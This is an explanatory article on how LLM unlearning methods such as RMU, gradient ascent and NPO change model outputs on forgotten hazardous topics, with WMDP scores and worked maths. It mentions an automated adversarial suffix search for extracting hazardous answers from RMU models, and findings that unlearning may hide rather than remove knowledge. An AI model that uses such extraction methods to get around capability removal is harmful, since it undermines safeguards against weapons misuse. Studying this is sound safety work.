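# What unlearned language models say about the hazardous topics they were made to forget

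## What unlearning changes in a model, and five kinds of answer that result

Machine unlearning means changing a trained large language model so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge and keeps everything else. The change is usually a short round of further training, or some other edit to the weights, the billions of numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Several groups want this. People may have a legal right to have their personal data deleted, publishers object to models that can recite their books, and a developer may want to release a model that cannot help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Training a new model from scratch without the unwanted text would also leave the knowledge out, but few can afford it.

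Most research on unlearning focuses on whether the knowledge is gone, and less on what the model writes in its place. On a forgotten topic, an unlearned model may produce gibberish, repeat a single word until it reaches its length limit, confidently state a falsehood, chat without conveying anything, or write that it does not know. Models that respond in these different ways can have nearly the same score on the standard test of forgetting. The way a language model turns its internal numbers into a sentence helps explain how this is possible.

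### From activations to text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a vector of numbers for it, known as its activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: if zᵢ is the logit of token i, then

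pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

If only three tokens are serious candidates, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the top logit rises from 2 to 10, that token's probability exceeds 99.9%. The model then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. An odd token therefore becomes part of the input for every later token, so one mistake can lead to others.

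Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how spread out these probabilities are. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text, with lower values meaning better prediction. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 10 means that the model predicted the text as well, on average, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

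*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) measures fluency by reverse perplexity, which is how hard the unlearned model's output is for a second, unmodified model to predict. A lower score is taken to mean more fluent text, but a word repeated forty times is also easy to predict. On one of the models tested, Llama3-8B, every unlearning method scored better than the original model, although unlearning is very unlikely to have improved the writing.

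### What the training objective leaves open

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, give the usual training objective as a sum of two terms:

total loss = (average forget loss over the forget set) + λ × (average retain loss over the retain set).

The forget set contains texts or questions that cover the knowledge the model should lose. The retain set contains material on which the model should behave as before, and λ sets the balance between the two. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the total.

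The retain loss is typically either the ordinary training loss on the retain texts or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities on those texts have moved from the old model's. Both losses have a clear target, either the retain texts themselves or the old model's probabilities.

Many forget losses have no such target. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, raises the model's loss on forget texts, which lowers the probability of the correct answer. Because probabilities must sum to one, the probability removed from the correct answer goes to other strings, and nothing in the forget loss determines which. Common statements of the goal also leave the replacement unspecified. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), for example, follows an earlier definition in which the output should deviate as far as possible from the undesirable response.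 Most strings that deviate from a response are not English.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, call this untargeted unlearning. Targeted unlearning trains the model toward a specified response, such as "I don't know". *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses the same distinction and works on untargeted unlearning. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, object to untargeted unlearning because, with methods that merely suppress an answer, "there is no control over the output".

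A method can also have a training target that doesn't specify what text the model should write. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) pushes the activations on forget texts toward a fixed random vector, but doesn't specify which words the model should then produce. Yuan and colleagues' own untargeted method trains the model to guess at random, with equal probability for every token. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), Gandikota and colleagues' method, aims at readable text by training the model toward what it would write as a novice.

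### What a score near 25% measures

The standard test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). It has 3,668 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They cover precursors to dangerous knowledge, related topics and components of it, so that researchers can test a model without publishing instructions. To check that a model keeps its other knowledge, most papers use MMLU (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*), which has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Guessing scores 25% on either test. When Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, its score on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

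Both tests use the same scoring. The model reads the question and its options, and the evaluation software counts whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D has the highest logit as the answer. The model writes nothing, and the software ignores the rest of its vocabulary. If the token "keen" had a far higher logit than any of the four letters, the model would begin with "keen" when writing freely, but the software would still record the highest-scoring letter as a normal answer.

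A score near 25% therefore means that the order of the four logits no longer tracks the right option. This is decent evidence that the model no longer uses the knowledge in this format. (A score far *below* 25% would be a bad sign, because a model can only avoid the right answer reliably if it still encodes it.) The score doesn't measure the other tokens, or the hundreds of steps that make up a written reply. In tests by Gandikota and colleagues on Zephyr-7B, RMU and ELM brought the biology score to nearly the same level, 30.5% and 29.7%, but the reverse perplexity of the text was 24.8 for RMU and 10.9 for ELM, against 6.0 for the original model.

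### Five kinds of answer

In this harmless example, someone has made a model unlearn baking and then asks it why bakers let bread dough rest before baking it. All the answers below are invented for illustration.

| Kind of answer | Constructed example |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, before unlearning | "The yeast gives off gas, and the gas makes the dough rise." |
| Incoherent text | "Dough copper the of seventeen resting if lantern under bright so." |
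| Repetition or collapse | "rest rest rest rest rest rest rest rest" |
| Generic or invented substitute | "Resting lets the salt evaporate, as a Viennese baker showed in 1871." |
| Fluent ignorance | "People do all sorts of things in a kitchen, and patience often pays off." |
| Refusal or admission of ignorance | "I'm sorry, I don't know why bakers do that." |

*Incoherent text* does not read as sentences, and no single word or phrase dominates it. In *repetition*, one token or short phrase fills most of the answer. Both are useless to the reader, but token counts can distinguish them. Yuan and colleagues compute the entropy of the tokens in a finished output and divide it by the logarithm of the output's length, so eight copies of one token score 0 and eight different tokens score 1. This measures the entropy of the text, not of the model's predictions. *Contrastive Representation Shaping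 for LLM Unlearning* (2026) similarly measures the share of the output taken up by its most frequent four-token sequence, and also uses a classifier to estimate how likely the text is to be gibberish.

A *substitute* answers the question fluently, but its content does not come from the forgotten knowledge. It may be generic ("it needs time to cool down", which could be said of almost any food) or invented, like the Viennese baker. The invented kind is a confabulation, a fluent and confident answer whose content is made up. *Fluent ignorance* is just as readable, but it shows no knowledge of the topic and makes no claim about it, so unlike a confabulation it could not leave a reader believing something false about dough. In practice, telling the two apart takes a judge. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) uses a language model to score each answer from 0 to 10 on four scales, for fluency, for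 whether it is a relevant refusal, for made-up content and for how far it departs from the truth. A confabulation and a piece of fluent ignorance could both get full marks for fluency and low marks as refusals, but their scores for made-up content would differ.

A *refusal or admission of ignorance* differs from fluent ignorance because the user can see that the model won't or can't answer. The rejection rate is the share of forget-set questions that receive such an answer. It counts both "I can't help with that" and "I don't know", although they mean different things, and a high rate doesn't prove that the model has forgotten. Gu and colleagues found that a model trained to give "I don't know" answers often declined open questions on hazardous biology but still did well on the multiple-choice version. They call this masked knowledge.

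A single output can fit more than one row of the table. Peleg and colleagues show an answer from a model unlearned with JensUn that begins with part of its trained refusal and continues with irrelevant names. The same method can also produce different kinds of answer. Gu and colleagues asked unlearned models about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks. The model treated with NPO (Negative Preference Optimization, a damped form of gradient ascent) repeated abnormal tokens, as one might expect from that family of methods. The model treated with RMU, a method better known for producing gibberish, gave a fabricated description of the drug.

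### What a model that never learned would write

By the traditional standard, an unlearned model should answer as a retrained reference model would, meaning a model trained in the same way on the same data minus the forget set. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) states this standard formally. Let D be the training data and F the forget set. Training involves chance, so retraining on D without F yields a distribution over possible models. Unlearning is exact if it yields the same distribution, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions is at most some tolerance τ. The distance can be measured on the models' weights or on their behaviour.

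A retrained model is easy to build for TOFU, a test about 200 invented authors, because researchers can fine-tune one copy of a model on all the authors and another on only those it should keep. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked three models which of a fictitious writer's books most reflects his father's work as a radiologist. The original model gave the title it had learned. The retrained model, which had never seen this writer, answered "The X-Ray of Shadows", which is not one of his books in TOFU. A collapsed model wrote "keen keen keen". The log-likelihood was −0.0074 for the learned title, −0.9984 for the made-up title and −1.5005 for the string of "keen". Training a model to push likelihood as low as possible therefore moves it toward the collapsed model rather than the retrained one it is supposed to imitate.

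The reference model often confabulates. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o judge a retrained TOFU model's answers on the forget set, and it classed 74% of them as hallucinations. An unlearning method could therefore match the reference model perfectly and still mislead most people who ask about the forgotten material.

Researchers disagree about which kind of answer an unlearned model should give. Yuan and colleagues prefer that it avoid the content or show ignorance. *BLADE* (2026) defends the non-language strings its method sometimes produces, arguing that obvious nonsense misleads nobody, while a plausible wrong answer may. Peleg and colleagues find both gibberish and harmful fabrications unacceptable and train the model to refuse. Lu and colleagues object to refusals because a model that declines to discuss one person reveals who asked for deletion. Their objection is sound for private data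 but has little force for hazardous biology, where there is no such person to expose.

For hazardous knowledge, the reference model is mostly hypothetical. Nobody can list every passage in a web-scale corpus that bears on virology, let alone pay to retrain a model without them, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference for large language models. Yoon and colleagues go further and argue that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability, because it corresponds to no well-defined part of the training data. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for something else, but most of the field still uses it for this kind of suppression.

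### Damage to one topic and damage to every answer

When an unlearned model answers questions from the forget set with nonsense, it can have lost only the targeted topic or stopped working altogether. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports that a model trained with gradient ascent answered "always always always" to questions from the forget set. It gave the same answer to questions from the retain set about real authors and world facts, so the damage was not limited to the targeted topic. The *BLADE* model also produces non-language on forget questions, but its answers on the retain set remain coherent. Only open questions on unrelated subjects can tell these two cases apart.

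MMLU is a poor substitute for such questions because, like WMDP, it only tests how well a model ranks four answer letters. Li and colleagues tested an older method called LLMU on Zephyr-7B. The model could no longer hold a conversation afterward, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.00. Yet its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 44.7%, which is still far above chance.

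Much of the damage from unlearning falls between a contained gap and a general collapse. One model that Yuan and colleagues examined, treated with gradient ascent and a retain loss, correctly placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris but then added "work work work". The usual measure of word overlap with the correct answer still gave it a full score. Other damage appears when a question uses vocabulary from the forgotten topic. Peleg and colleagues made models unlearn the Challenger disaster and then asked which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word "Challenger". The original model answered L. After training on an earlier dataset in which the word occurred only in the material to forget, five of the six methods they compared produced a wrong answer or gibberish, and the RMU model repeated the word "Answer". Damage can also spread to neighbouring subjects. Li and colleagues found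 that RMU, aimed at hazardous biology and cyberattacks, also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

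## Incoherent text from steering the model's activations

RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, is the method researchers most often associate with gibberish. Unlike most training, it works on activations many layers before the model's output.

### How RMU moves an activation

RMU starts with two copies of the model and trains one while the other stays frozen. The developer picks one layer (layer 7 of 32 for Zephyr-7B) and draws a random vector u with as many entries as an activation has, 4,096 in this model. Each entry is a random number between 0 and 1. The software rescales u to length 1 and keeps it fixed throughout training. Because no entry is negative, two separate draws of u would point in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.75 (1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles).

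A number c, the scale, sets the length of the target, which is c·u. The forget loss is the squared distance from that target:

forget loss = average over forget texts of (1/L) Σₜ ‖hₜ − c·u‖²

Here hₜ is the activation of token t at the chosen layer, in the copy under training, and L is the number of tokens in the text. Li and colleagues set c to 6.5 for Zephyr-7B. Suppose a token's activation has length 2 and is at right angles to u. Its squared distance from the target is 2² + 6.5² = 46.25. If training turns the activation to point along u without changing its length, the squared distance falls to (6.5 − 2)² = 20.25. For the distance to reach zero, the activation must also grow to length 6.5. Training therefore turns and stretches the activations of every token in a forget text, including words like "the" and "of".

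The retain loss has the same form, but its target is the frozen copy's activation for the same token of ordinary text:

retain loss = average over retain texts of (1/L) Σₜ ‖hₜ − hₜ(frozen)‖²

The total loss is the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, with α = 1200 for Zephyr-7B. Unlearning still works despite this large weight because the retain loss is zero at the start, when the two copies are identical, and grows only if their activations on ordinary text differ.

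Training changes weights only in the MLP blocks of layers 5, 6 and 7. These blocks process each token separately. Training alternates between biology and cybersecurity texts and lasts for at most 500 batches. Different models need different settings. For the larger Yi-34B, Li and colleagues used layer 15, a c of 300 and an α of 350.

The forget texts are biology papers and passages from code repositories, and the retain texts come from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues had also collected retain texts on general biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the retain texts were very different from the forget texts. As a result, the training data doesn't show where hazardous biology ends and ordinary biology begins. On Zephyr-7B, the MMLU score for virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9% (chance level), while college biology fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%. Łucki and colleagues found in *An Adversarial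 Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) that answers to harmless questions, such as how to protect oneself from bacteria, also degrade. The damage is slight on topics further from the hazardous ones. In a test of world knowledge by Gu and colleagues, the RMU model answered 1,597 questions correctly and the original 1,591.

### Why the loss does not determine the output

Both terms of the loss compare activations at layer 7. The calculation doesn't involve layers 8 to 32 or the final step that converts a vector into logits, and their weights don't change. Training therefore can't favour a refusal over a false statement, or a false statement over noise. The model's text about a forgotten topic is a by-product of the unchanged upper layers processing an input unlike any they received in their original training.

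The target vector doesn't have to represent anything. In their initial release, Li and colleagues used a method called CuT, which pushed activations in a direction meant to represent a novice. Further tests showed that the forgetting came from the greater length of the activations, not from the direction. They then replaced the direction with a random one, kept the length, and got the same benchmark scores. A novice-like direction might still give more readable text than a random one, but those scores can't show whether it does.

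A later experiment complicates the claim that length is what matters. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) replaced the squared distance with a loss based on the cosine, which depends on direction but not length. They rated each model on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines forgetting with retained ability. Their version beat RMU on three of four models, for example by 0.35 to 0.28 on Olmo3-7B. On the fourth, Llama3.1-8B, it scored 0.00, meaning its general ability had dropped to about chance level. They also let α vary during training, so the gains can't be attributed to the cosine loss alone, but a model can evidently forget under a loss that sets no target length.

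### How a displaced activation becomes nonsense

In an intact model, the vector for a token at layer 7 holds what the model has computed so far about that token and the words before it. The later layers get all their information about the prompt from these vectors. If training has moved every vector in the prompt to c·u, the vectors are almost identical, and the later layers can no longer distinguish "yeast" from "oven". Ordinary text also rarely or never produces vectors near c·u, so the later layers never learned to do anything useful with them.

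The model still produces a token when its activations have been steered into an unusual state, because the last step computes logits from whatever vector it receives. Unless earlier training has linked that state to a phrase like "I don't know", the token has no particular connection with the question.

Lengthening the activations probably makes the text more incoherent. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and the same addition changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one, so later layers are less able to correct a long activation. This would explain Li and colleagues' observation that later layers have difficulty processing activations lengthened by an earlier layer.

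Li and colleagues also checked whether the right answer could still be read from the network's activations. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to pick the correct option on half of the WMDP questions, and tested it on the other half. At every layer of the RMU models, the probe did only slightly better than chance, so a simple classifier could not reliably find the answer behind the incoherent text. But they also concede that RMU, which changes only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

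### Lower confidence in each token

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, put this account into mathematical form. They assume that a well-unlearned model moves every token of a forget text to

h = c·u + ε,

where ε is a small random error from a normal distribution with variance η. Let z stand for c·u, g for the computation in all the later layers, and W for the matrix that converts the last vector into logits. For a small ε, a linear approximation gives

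logits ≈ W·(g(z) + J·ε),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of g at z. The logits then follow a normal distribution with mean W·g(z) and covariance η·W·J·Jᵀ·Wᵀ. The mean doesn't depend on the prompt. All that distinguishes one prompt from another is ε, the residue that training failed to remove, which the later layers may amplify. Dang and colleagues conclude that the logits are partly random, that the model has low confidence in its tokens, and that it therefore writes wrong or nonsensical answers. A larger c could add to the randomness, though they note that g is too nonlinear for a complete analysis.

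The proof depends on two strong assumptions, that every token lands near the target, including those the model has just written, and that each activation is independent of the words before it. It doesn't prove the step from random logits to low confidence, which rests on earlier findings that neural networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Taken literally, the formula also allows a different failure, in which the model repeats a single word because one token's lead in W·g(z) is too large for the random part to overcome at any position.

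Dang and colleagues tested the prediction on Zephyr-7B with the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. They had the model generate 30 tokens for each question, always choosing the most probable next token, and recorded the highest logit at each step. After RMU, these values were lower than in the original model and clustered more tightly. The result agrees with the prediction, but the highest logit is an imperfect measure of confidence. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. A drop in the highest logit could therefore come from a flatter distribution or from all the logits falling by the same amount.

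Gu and colleagues looked only at the first token of a reply to the biology questions. The RMU model's ten highest logits were relatively small, like the original model's, whereas models trained with gradient ascent gave very large logits to a few tokens. So RMU doesn't produce gradient ascent's extreme preference for one token, at least at the first step.

### Scaling the push to the activation

The same experiments showed a weakness in the fixed scale c. Activations tend to be longer in later layers. With c at 6.5, Dang and colleagues found that RMU worked on Zephyr-7B at layers 3 to 10, where the activations started shorter than 6.5 and grew toward it during training. From layer 11 onward, the activations started longer than 6.5, their length stayed the same, and the forget loss did not converge.

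Adaptive RMU addresses this by replacing c with β·‖h(frozen)‖, where ‖h(frozen)‖ is the length of the frozen model's activation for the same forget text and β is a constant. With β = 5, the value used in the reported results, an activation of length 2 has a target of length 10 and one of length 20 has a target of length 100, so the push always lengthens the activation. The developer still has to find β by trial, but no longer needs a separate c for each layer.

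At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU lowered the biology score to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for RMU in the same experiments. It also lowered MMLU slightly more, to 55.0% compared with 56.8%. These scores don't show how pushing the activations farther affects the text the model generates. If displaced activations cause the incoherence, the text should become less coherent, but the model might instead go from noise to repeating a single token.

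### Disturbance that lasts through the later layers

Li and colleagues tracked the length of Yi-34B's activations during training. It rose sharply on the forget texts after about 200 steps, but stayed close to the frozen model's values on separate texts about general biology and computing, even though training had not used them. RMU can therefore distinguish fairly well between a research paper on a dangerous topic and ordinary material from the same discipline, at least on average over long passages, which contain much more text than a user's short question.

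Gandikota and colleagues compared RMU with ELM on Zephyr-7B and found that both methods produced abnormal activation lengths in the early layers when the model read forget texts. The lengths returned to normal in the middle layers under ELM but stayed abnormal through all the layers under RMU. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the abnormal lengths in the later layers damage RMU's fluency, since those layers play a large part in predicting text.

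The comparison can't establish this hypothesis, because ELM also trains the model's output probabilities directly, which could explain its better prose regardless of activation lengths. Results from a related method, Representation Noising (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024, *Representation Noising Effectively Prevents Harmful Fine-tuning on LLMs*), also raise doubts. It trains activations on harmful text to resemble random noise from a normal distribution, whereas RMU trains them toward a single point for every token, and it adds gradient ascent. In Gandikota and colleagues' tests, Representation Noising barely changed activation lengths at any layer, yet on Zephyr-7B its text was about as hard for a second model to predict as RMU's. Text can therefore be disfluent without abnormal activation lengths in the later layers. Such lengths may still be one cause, and in Representation Noising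 the cause may instead be gradient ascent.

Representation Noising also removed less cybersecurity knowledge than ELM. The biology score fell to 29.7%, as low as with ELM, but the cybersecurity score fell only to 37.7%. Linear probes still detected some cybersecurity knowledge in the activations, so a model can write badly about a topic and still retain some knowledge of it.

### How an answer breaks down

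An answer that fails in this way typically starts sensibly, then has a misspelled word, and gradually becomes nonsense. For the earlier example of a model made to forget baking, an invented answer might read: "Bakers let the dough rest because the yeest relases gasp under the sev lantern of of bright if."

The opening words of an answer need little knowledge of the topic. "Bakers let the dough rest because" mostly repeats the question, and the model can write it from grammar alone even if the activations have lost most of their content. The first word that depends on the topic is harder. Unusual and technical words often take several tokens, and each token has to fit the one before it, so one bad choice produces a misspelling. The model then has to predict the next token from both a displaced representation of the topic and text that no longer resembles English.

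Small error rates are enough to make text incoherent. If every token had a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a 30-token reply would be free of errors about 21% of the time, and a 100-token reply less than 1% of the time. In reality, each error makes the next more likely.

If unlearning displaced every token's activations equally from the beginning, as the strict form of Dang and colleagues' assumption holds, we would not expect a reply to start sensibly. A gradual breakdown suggests that the displacement is uneven. Words like "why" and "before" occur in all kinds of text, so the retain loss penalizes changes to their activations. Technical vocabulary occurs mainly in the forget texts, and the reply's activations may move closer to the target as it uses more technical words. This explanation is plausible, but it needs a token-by-token measurement to support it.

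Li and colleagues' published transcripts fit the pattern only loosely. They ran a long automated search for prompt suffixes that would make Yi-34B answer two hazardous questions after RMU. The reply to the biology question opened with the first words of the phrase that the search was trying to elicit, then cycled through a few short tokens. The reply to the cybersecurity question was incoherent from the start and consisted mainly of punctuation, single letters and short words. Li and colleagues call both replies gibberish, but by token counts the biology reply is closer to repetition. Both prompts also ended in nonsense suffixes from the search, so the transcripts are weak evidence about how RMU models answer ordinary questions.

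### When RMU produces an invention instead

Some RMU answers are coherent. For example, Gu and colleagues got a fluent but fabricated description of Vioxx from a model trained to forget the WMDP biology material.

This single example doesn't show how often RMU leads a model to invent content. The rejection rate doesn't show it either, because noise and invention both count as failures to refuse. But the example does show that steering activations toward a random vector doesn't always produce incoherent text. Another RMU model produced a different exception in Peleg and colleagues' Challenger test, where its output collapsed into repeating the word "Answer".

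The model may produce noise when a question is close to the forget texts and invented facts when it is further away. The biology forget set consists of papers behind questions on pathogens, viral engineering and the history of biological weapons. A question about a painkiller shares some vocabulary with these papers but concerns a different subject, so its activations might move only part of the way toward c·u. The later layers would then receive a mixture of the original meaning and the random vector. That mixture might contain enough information for the model to produce the usual phrases about what a medicine treats and how it works, but not enough to select the right facts. This would explain the Vioxx answer, but it is conjecture because the example doesn't include a measurement of how far the activations moved.

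The strength of the push, c, could have a similar effect. Dang and colleagues measured the cosine between u and the activations of forget texts at several values of c. As c rose, most of the cosines approached 1, and accuracy on both WMDP and MMLU fell faster and further. A weak push would probably leave correct or slightly wrong answers, a moderate one would lead to made-up answers, and a strong one would produce incoherent text. The measurements support a link from c to the activations and the scores, but the link from the activations to the kind of text is untested. The choice of layer also matters, because a c that overwhelms activations at layer 7 can leave those at layer 20 unchanged.

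Differences between models are better documented. Atil and colleagues applied RMU to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On their combined scale, Mistral-7B rose from 0.28 to 0.40, but Llama3.1-8B stayed at 0.29, Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 0.30, and Olmo3-7B rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. When Gandikota and colleagues applied RMU to Llama3-8B, its biology score fell only to 49.4%, but its MMLU score fell from 62.1% to 40.1%, and the text it wrote still scored as fluent. A model that RMU has barely changed will probably answer questions on a hazardous topic correctly, rather than with incoherent or invented text.

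In Atil and colleagues' tests, Adaptive RMU mostly did not correct the failures of ordinary RMU, although it should have if the fixed c had been too small for those models' activations. Qwen2.5-7B again stayed at 0.30 and Olmo3-7B reached only 0.28, while Mistral-7B, the one model on which ordinary RMU had worked well, dropped to 0.00. Something other than activation length must therefore explain the difference between these models. One candidate is the weight of the retain loss, since Atil and colleagues found that its best value varied substantially between models and datasets.

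The method of choosing tokens may also affect the kind of incoherent text the model produces. When the logits hardly change from one position to the next, always taking the most probable token favours repetition, while sampling at random from the same probabilities would give a mixture of unrelated words. Two researchers could therefore ask the same RMU model the same question and report different kinds of failure.

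Researchers could test much of this with a fairly simple experiment. They would ask one RMU model questions less and less related to the forget texts, measure the cosine similarity between u and the activations at the steered layer, and classify each answer as correct, invented, repetitive or incoherent. If partly displaced activations cause the model to invent answers, the invented answers should cluster at intermediate similarities and the incoherent ones near 1.

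## Repetition and collapse from gradient ascent and its variants

Unlike RMU, which acts on activations in an early layer, gradient ascent acts on the model's final probabilities. Training lowers the probability of each token in a forget text and can change any weight that affects it. Models trained this way often end up repeating one token. Two later variants, NPO and SimNPO, make the training gentler but can still cause the same collapse.

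### One step of gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers the loss −log p, where p is the probability of the correct next token. Gradient ascent raises it. Differentiating −log p with respect to each logit gives p − 1 for the correct token (the target) and pᵢ for any other token i. A step of size η up the loss therefore changes the logits by

target: −η(1 − p)

any other token i: +η·pᵢ

The increases in the other tokens' logits together equal the decrease in the logit of the token being unlearned. Each of the other tokens gains in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely one gains most. Each step multiplies the probability ratio of any two of these other tokens, a to b, by exp(η(pₐ − p_b)).

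Suppose the target has a probability of 0.5, two other tokens have 0.3 and 0.2, and η is 1. The target's logit falls by 0.5 and the other two rise by 0.3 and 0.2. After softmax, the probabilities are about 0.32, 0.43 and 0.26. Simply deleting the target and rescaling the rest would have kept the ratio of the survivors at 1.50, but the ascent step raises it to 1.66. Further steps widen the gap:

| Steps | Target | First survivor | Second survivor | Ratio of survivors | Entropy |
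|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 1.66 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 2.59 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7.18 | 0.38 |

The entropy rises at first because the target loses its lead, then falls as one alternative becomes dominant. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) makes the general point that suppressing the target doesn't guarantee a more uncertain prediction. The second alternative ends with less probability than it started with, although the loss doesn't penalize it directly.

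Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this kind of concentration the squeezing effect. They use it to explain why too much Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, makes even the preferred answers less likely. A preferred answer can lose probability, as the second survivor does in the table, if something else was already more probable. Ren's later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), attributes the effect to "improperly applied gradient ascent".

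The table treats the logits as if training could change them directly. Real training changes the weights, which the model uses for every text. Ren's analysis therefore includes a term for how similarly the network treats two inputs. The more similar the treatment, the more a training step on one input changes the model's predictions for the other. Lowering the probability of one author's biography will also disturb answers about other authors, and can disturb answers about unrelated subjects.

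### From one dominant token to 128 copies

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, tested gradient ascent and NPO on Llama-2-7b, using a dataset of invented people and their private details. When asked how fans could contact one of these people, the original model gave contact details, while both unlearned models repeated "at" until they reached the experiment's 128-token limit. The printed example shows only about ten copies, but the length can be worked out from Brunet's index, a measure of vocabulary reported next to it. The index is N^(V^(−0.165)), where N is the number of words and V is the number of different words, so it equals N when an answer repeats a single word. It was 128.0 for both answers.

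Xu and colleagues sampled tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one. A token needs a probability of about 99.5% at every step to have a 50% chance of being drawn 128 times in a row. Their settings made this easier to reach, because they used a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens the distribution, and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together covered 90% of the probability. Once "at" passed 90% on its own, it was the only token they could draw. Repetition also tends to reinforce itself, because in ordinary text a word that has already appeared many times in a row will probably appear again.

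The repeated string had a perplexity of 1.22 for gradient ascent and 1.25 for NPO, compared with 7.43 for the original model's answer. Lower perplexity indicates more fluent text, so by this measure the repeated string was more fluent than the answer. But when GPT-4o rated fluency from 1 to 5 across the whole forget set, gradient ascent scored 1.01, NPO 1.11, and the original model 4.90.

The word "at" plausibly survived unlearning because it often comes just before an address in this dataset. Xu and colleagues also took a prompt about an invented person's mailing address and translated the activations at each layer into the words they most favoured. In the NPO model, "address" appeared before layer 20 and "at" replaced it from that layer on. The model still represented the subject of the question in its middle layers but lost it before the output.

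Other repeated tokens are harder to explain. On TOFU, the same two methods produced strings of "$?" and of line breaks, though neither is a natural start to an answer about a novelist. Yuan and colleagues asked a model trained with gradient ascent and a retain loss about the books of an invented author, Takashi Nakamura, and it repeated "Nak", a piece of his surname. With a different retain loss, the model answered with one Cyrillic word, and it gave nearly the same word when asked about an author it should have remembered. The logit formula implies that probability will concentrate on some token, but which one is hard to predict, because a token that gains slightly at thousands of positions in the forget texts may overtake the token most likely to survive at any single position.

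Gradient ascent doesn't always lead to repetition, either. On Gemma-2-2b, Xu and colleagues found that it made the probabilities of the top candidate tokens more even, which seems to contradict the squeezing effect. The two results may come from different stages of the same process. The original Gemma model gave almost all the probability to one token. When training first lowers that token's probability, the other tokens' probabilities are all small and nearly equal, so the distribution flattens before another token becomes dominant, as in the first step of the table. A run that ends at this stage would produce varied noise, and a longer one would produce repetition. Xu and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method and dataset, so their comparisons can't confirm this.

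### A loss with no upper limit

Gradient ascent raises −log p, where p is the target's probability, and this quantity has no maximum. It is 4.6 when p is 0.01, 9.2 when p is 0.0001, and keeps growing as p approaches zero. The push on the target's logit is proportional to 1 − p, so it weakens as ordinary training raises p and strengthens as gradient ascent lowers it. With learning rate η, each step of gradient ascent lowers the logit by 0.5η when p is 0.5 and by almost η when p is near zero, for as long as training continues.

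In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) attribute catastrophic collapse, a rapid loss of the model's general abilities, to this persistent push. When they used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7b forget 1% of the authors in TOFU, the model came closest to the retrained reference model after six steps, then moved sharply away from it. They found that the best time to stop training varied from case to case without a clear pattern.

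GradDiff adds a retain loss, the ordinary training loss on the retain texts, to gradient ascent. This penalizes worse performance on those texts, but the forget loss, which is log p of the forget texts, can still fall without limit. Lowering it further can therefore outweigh any finite damage elsewhere.

Yuan and colleagues' results show that this protection is unreliable. On TOFU, where they scored general ability from 0 to 1, GradDiff got 0.67 after forgetting 1% of the authors, 0.00 after forgetting 5% and 0.56 after forgetting 10%. In the 5% run, answers about retained authors had a token entropy of 0.009, so nearly all of them consisted of one repeated token. In the 10% run, the entropy was 0.86, close to that of normal text. The 10% run had more training steps because it had twice as much forget data, and Yuan and colleagues found that additional steps let the retain loss repair some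 of the damage. When they used Kullback–Leibler divergence as the retain loss instead, the score was 0.00 in both the 5% and 10% runs.

### How NPO damps the push

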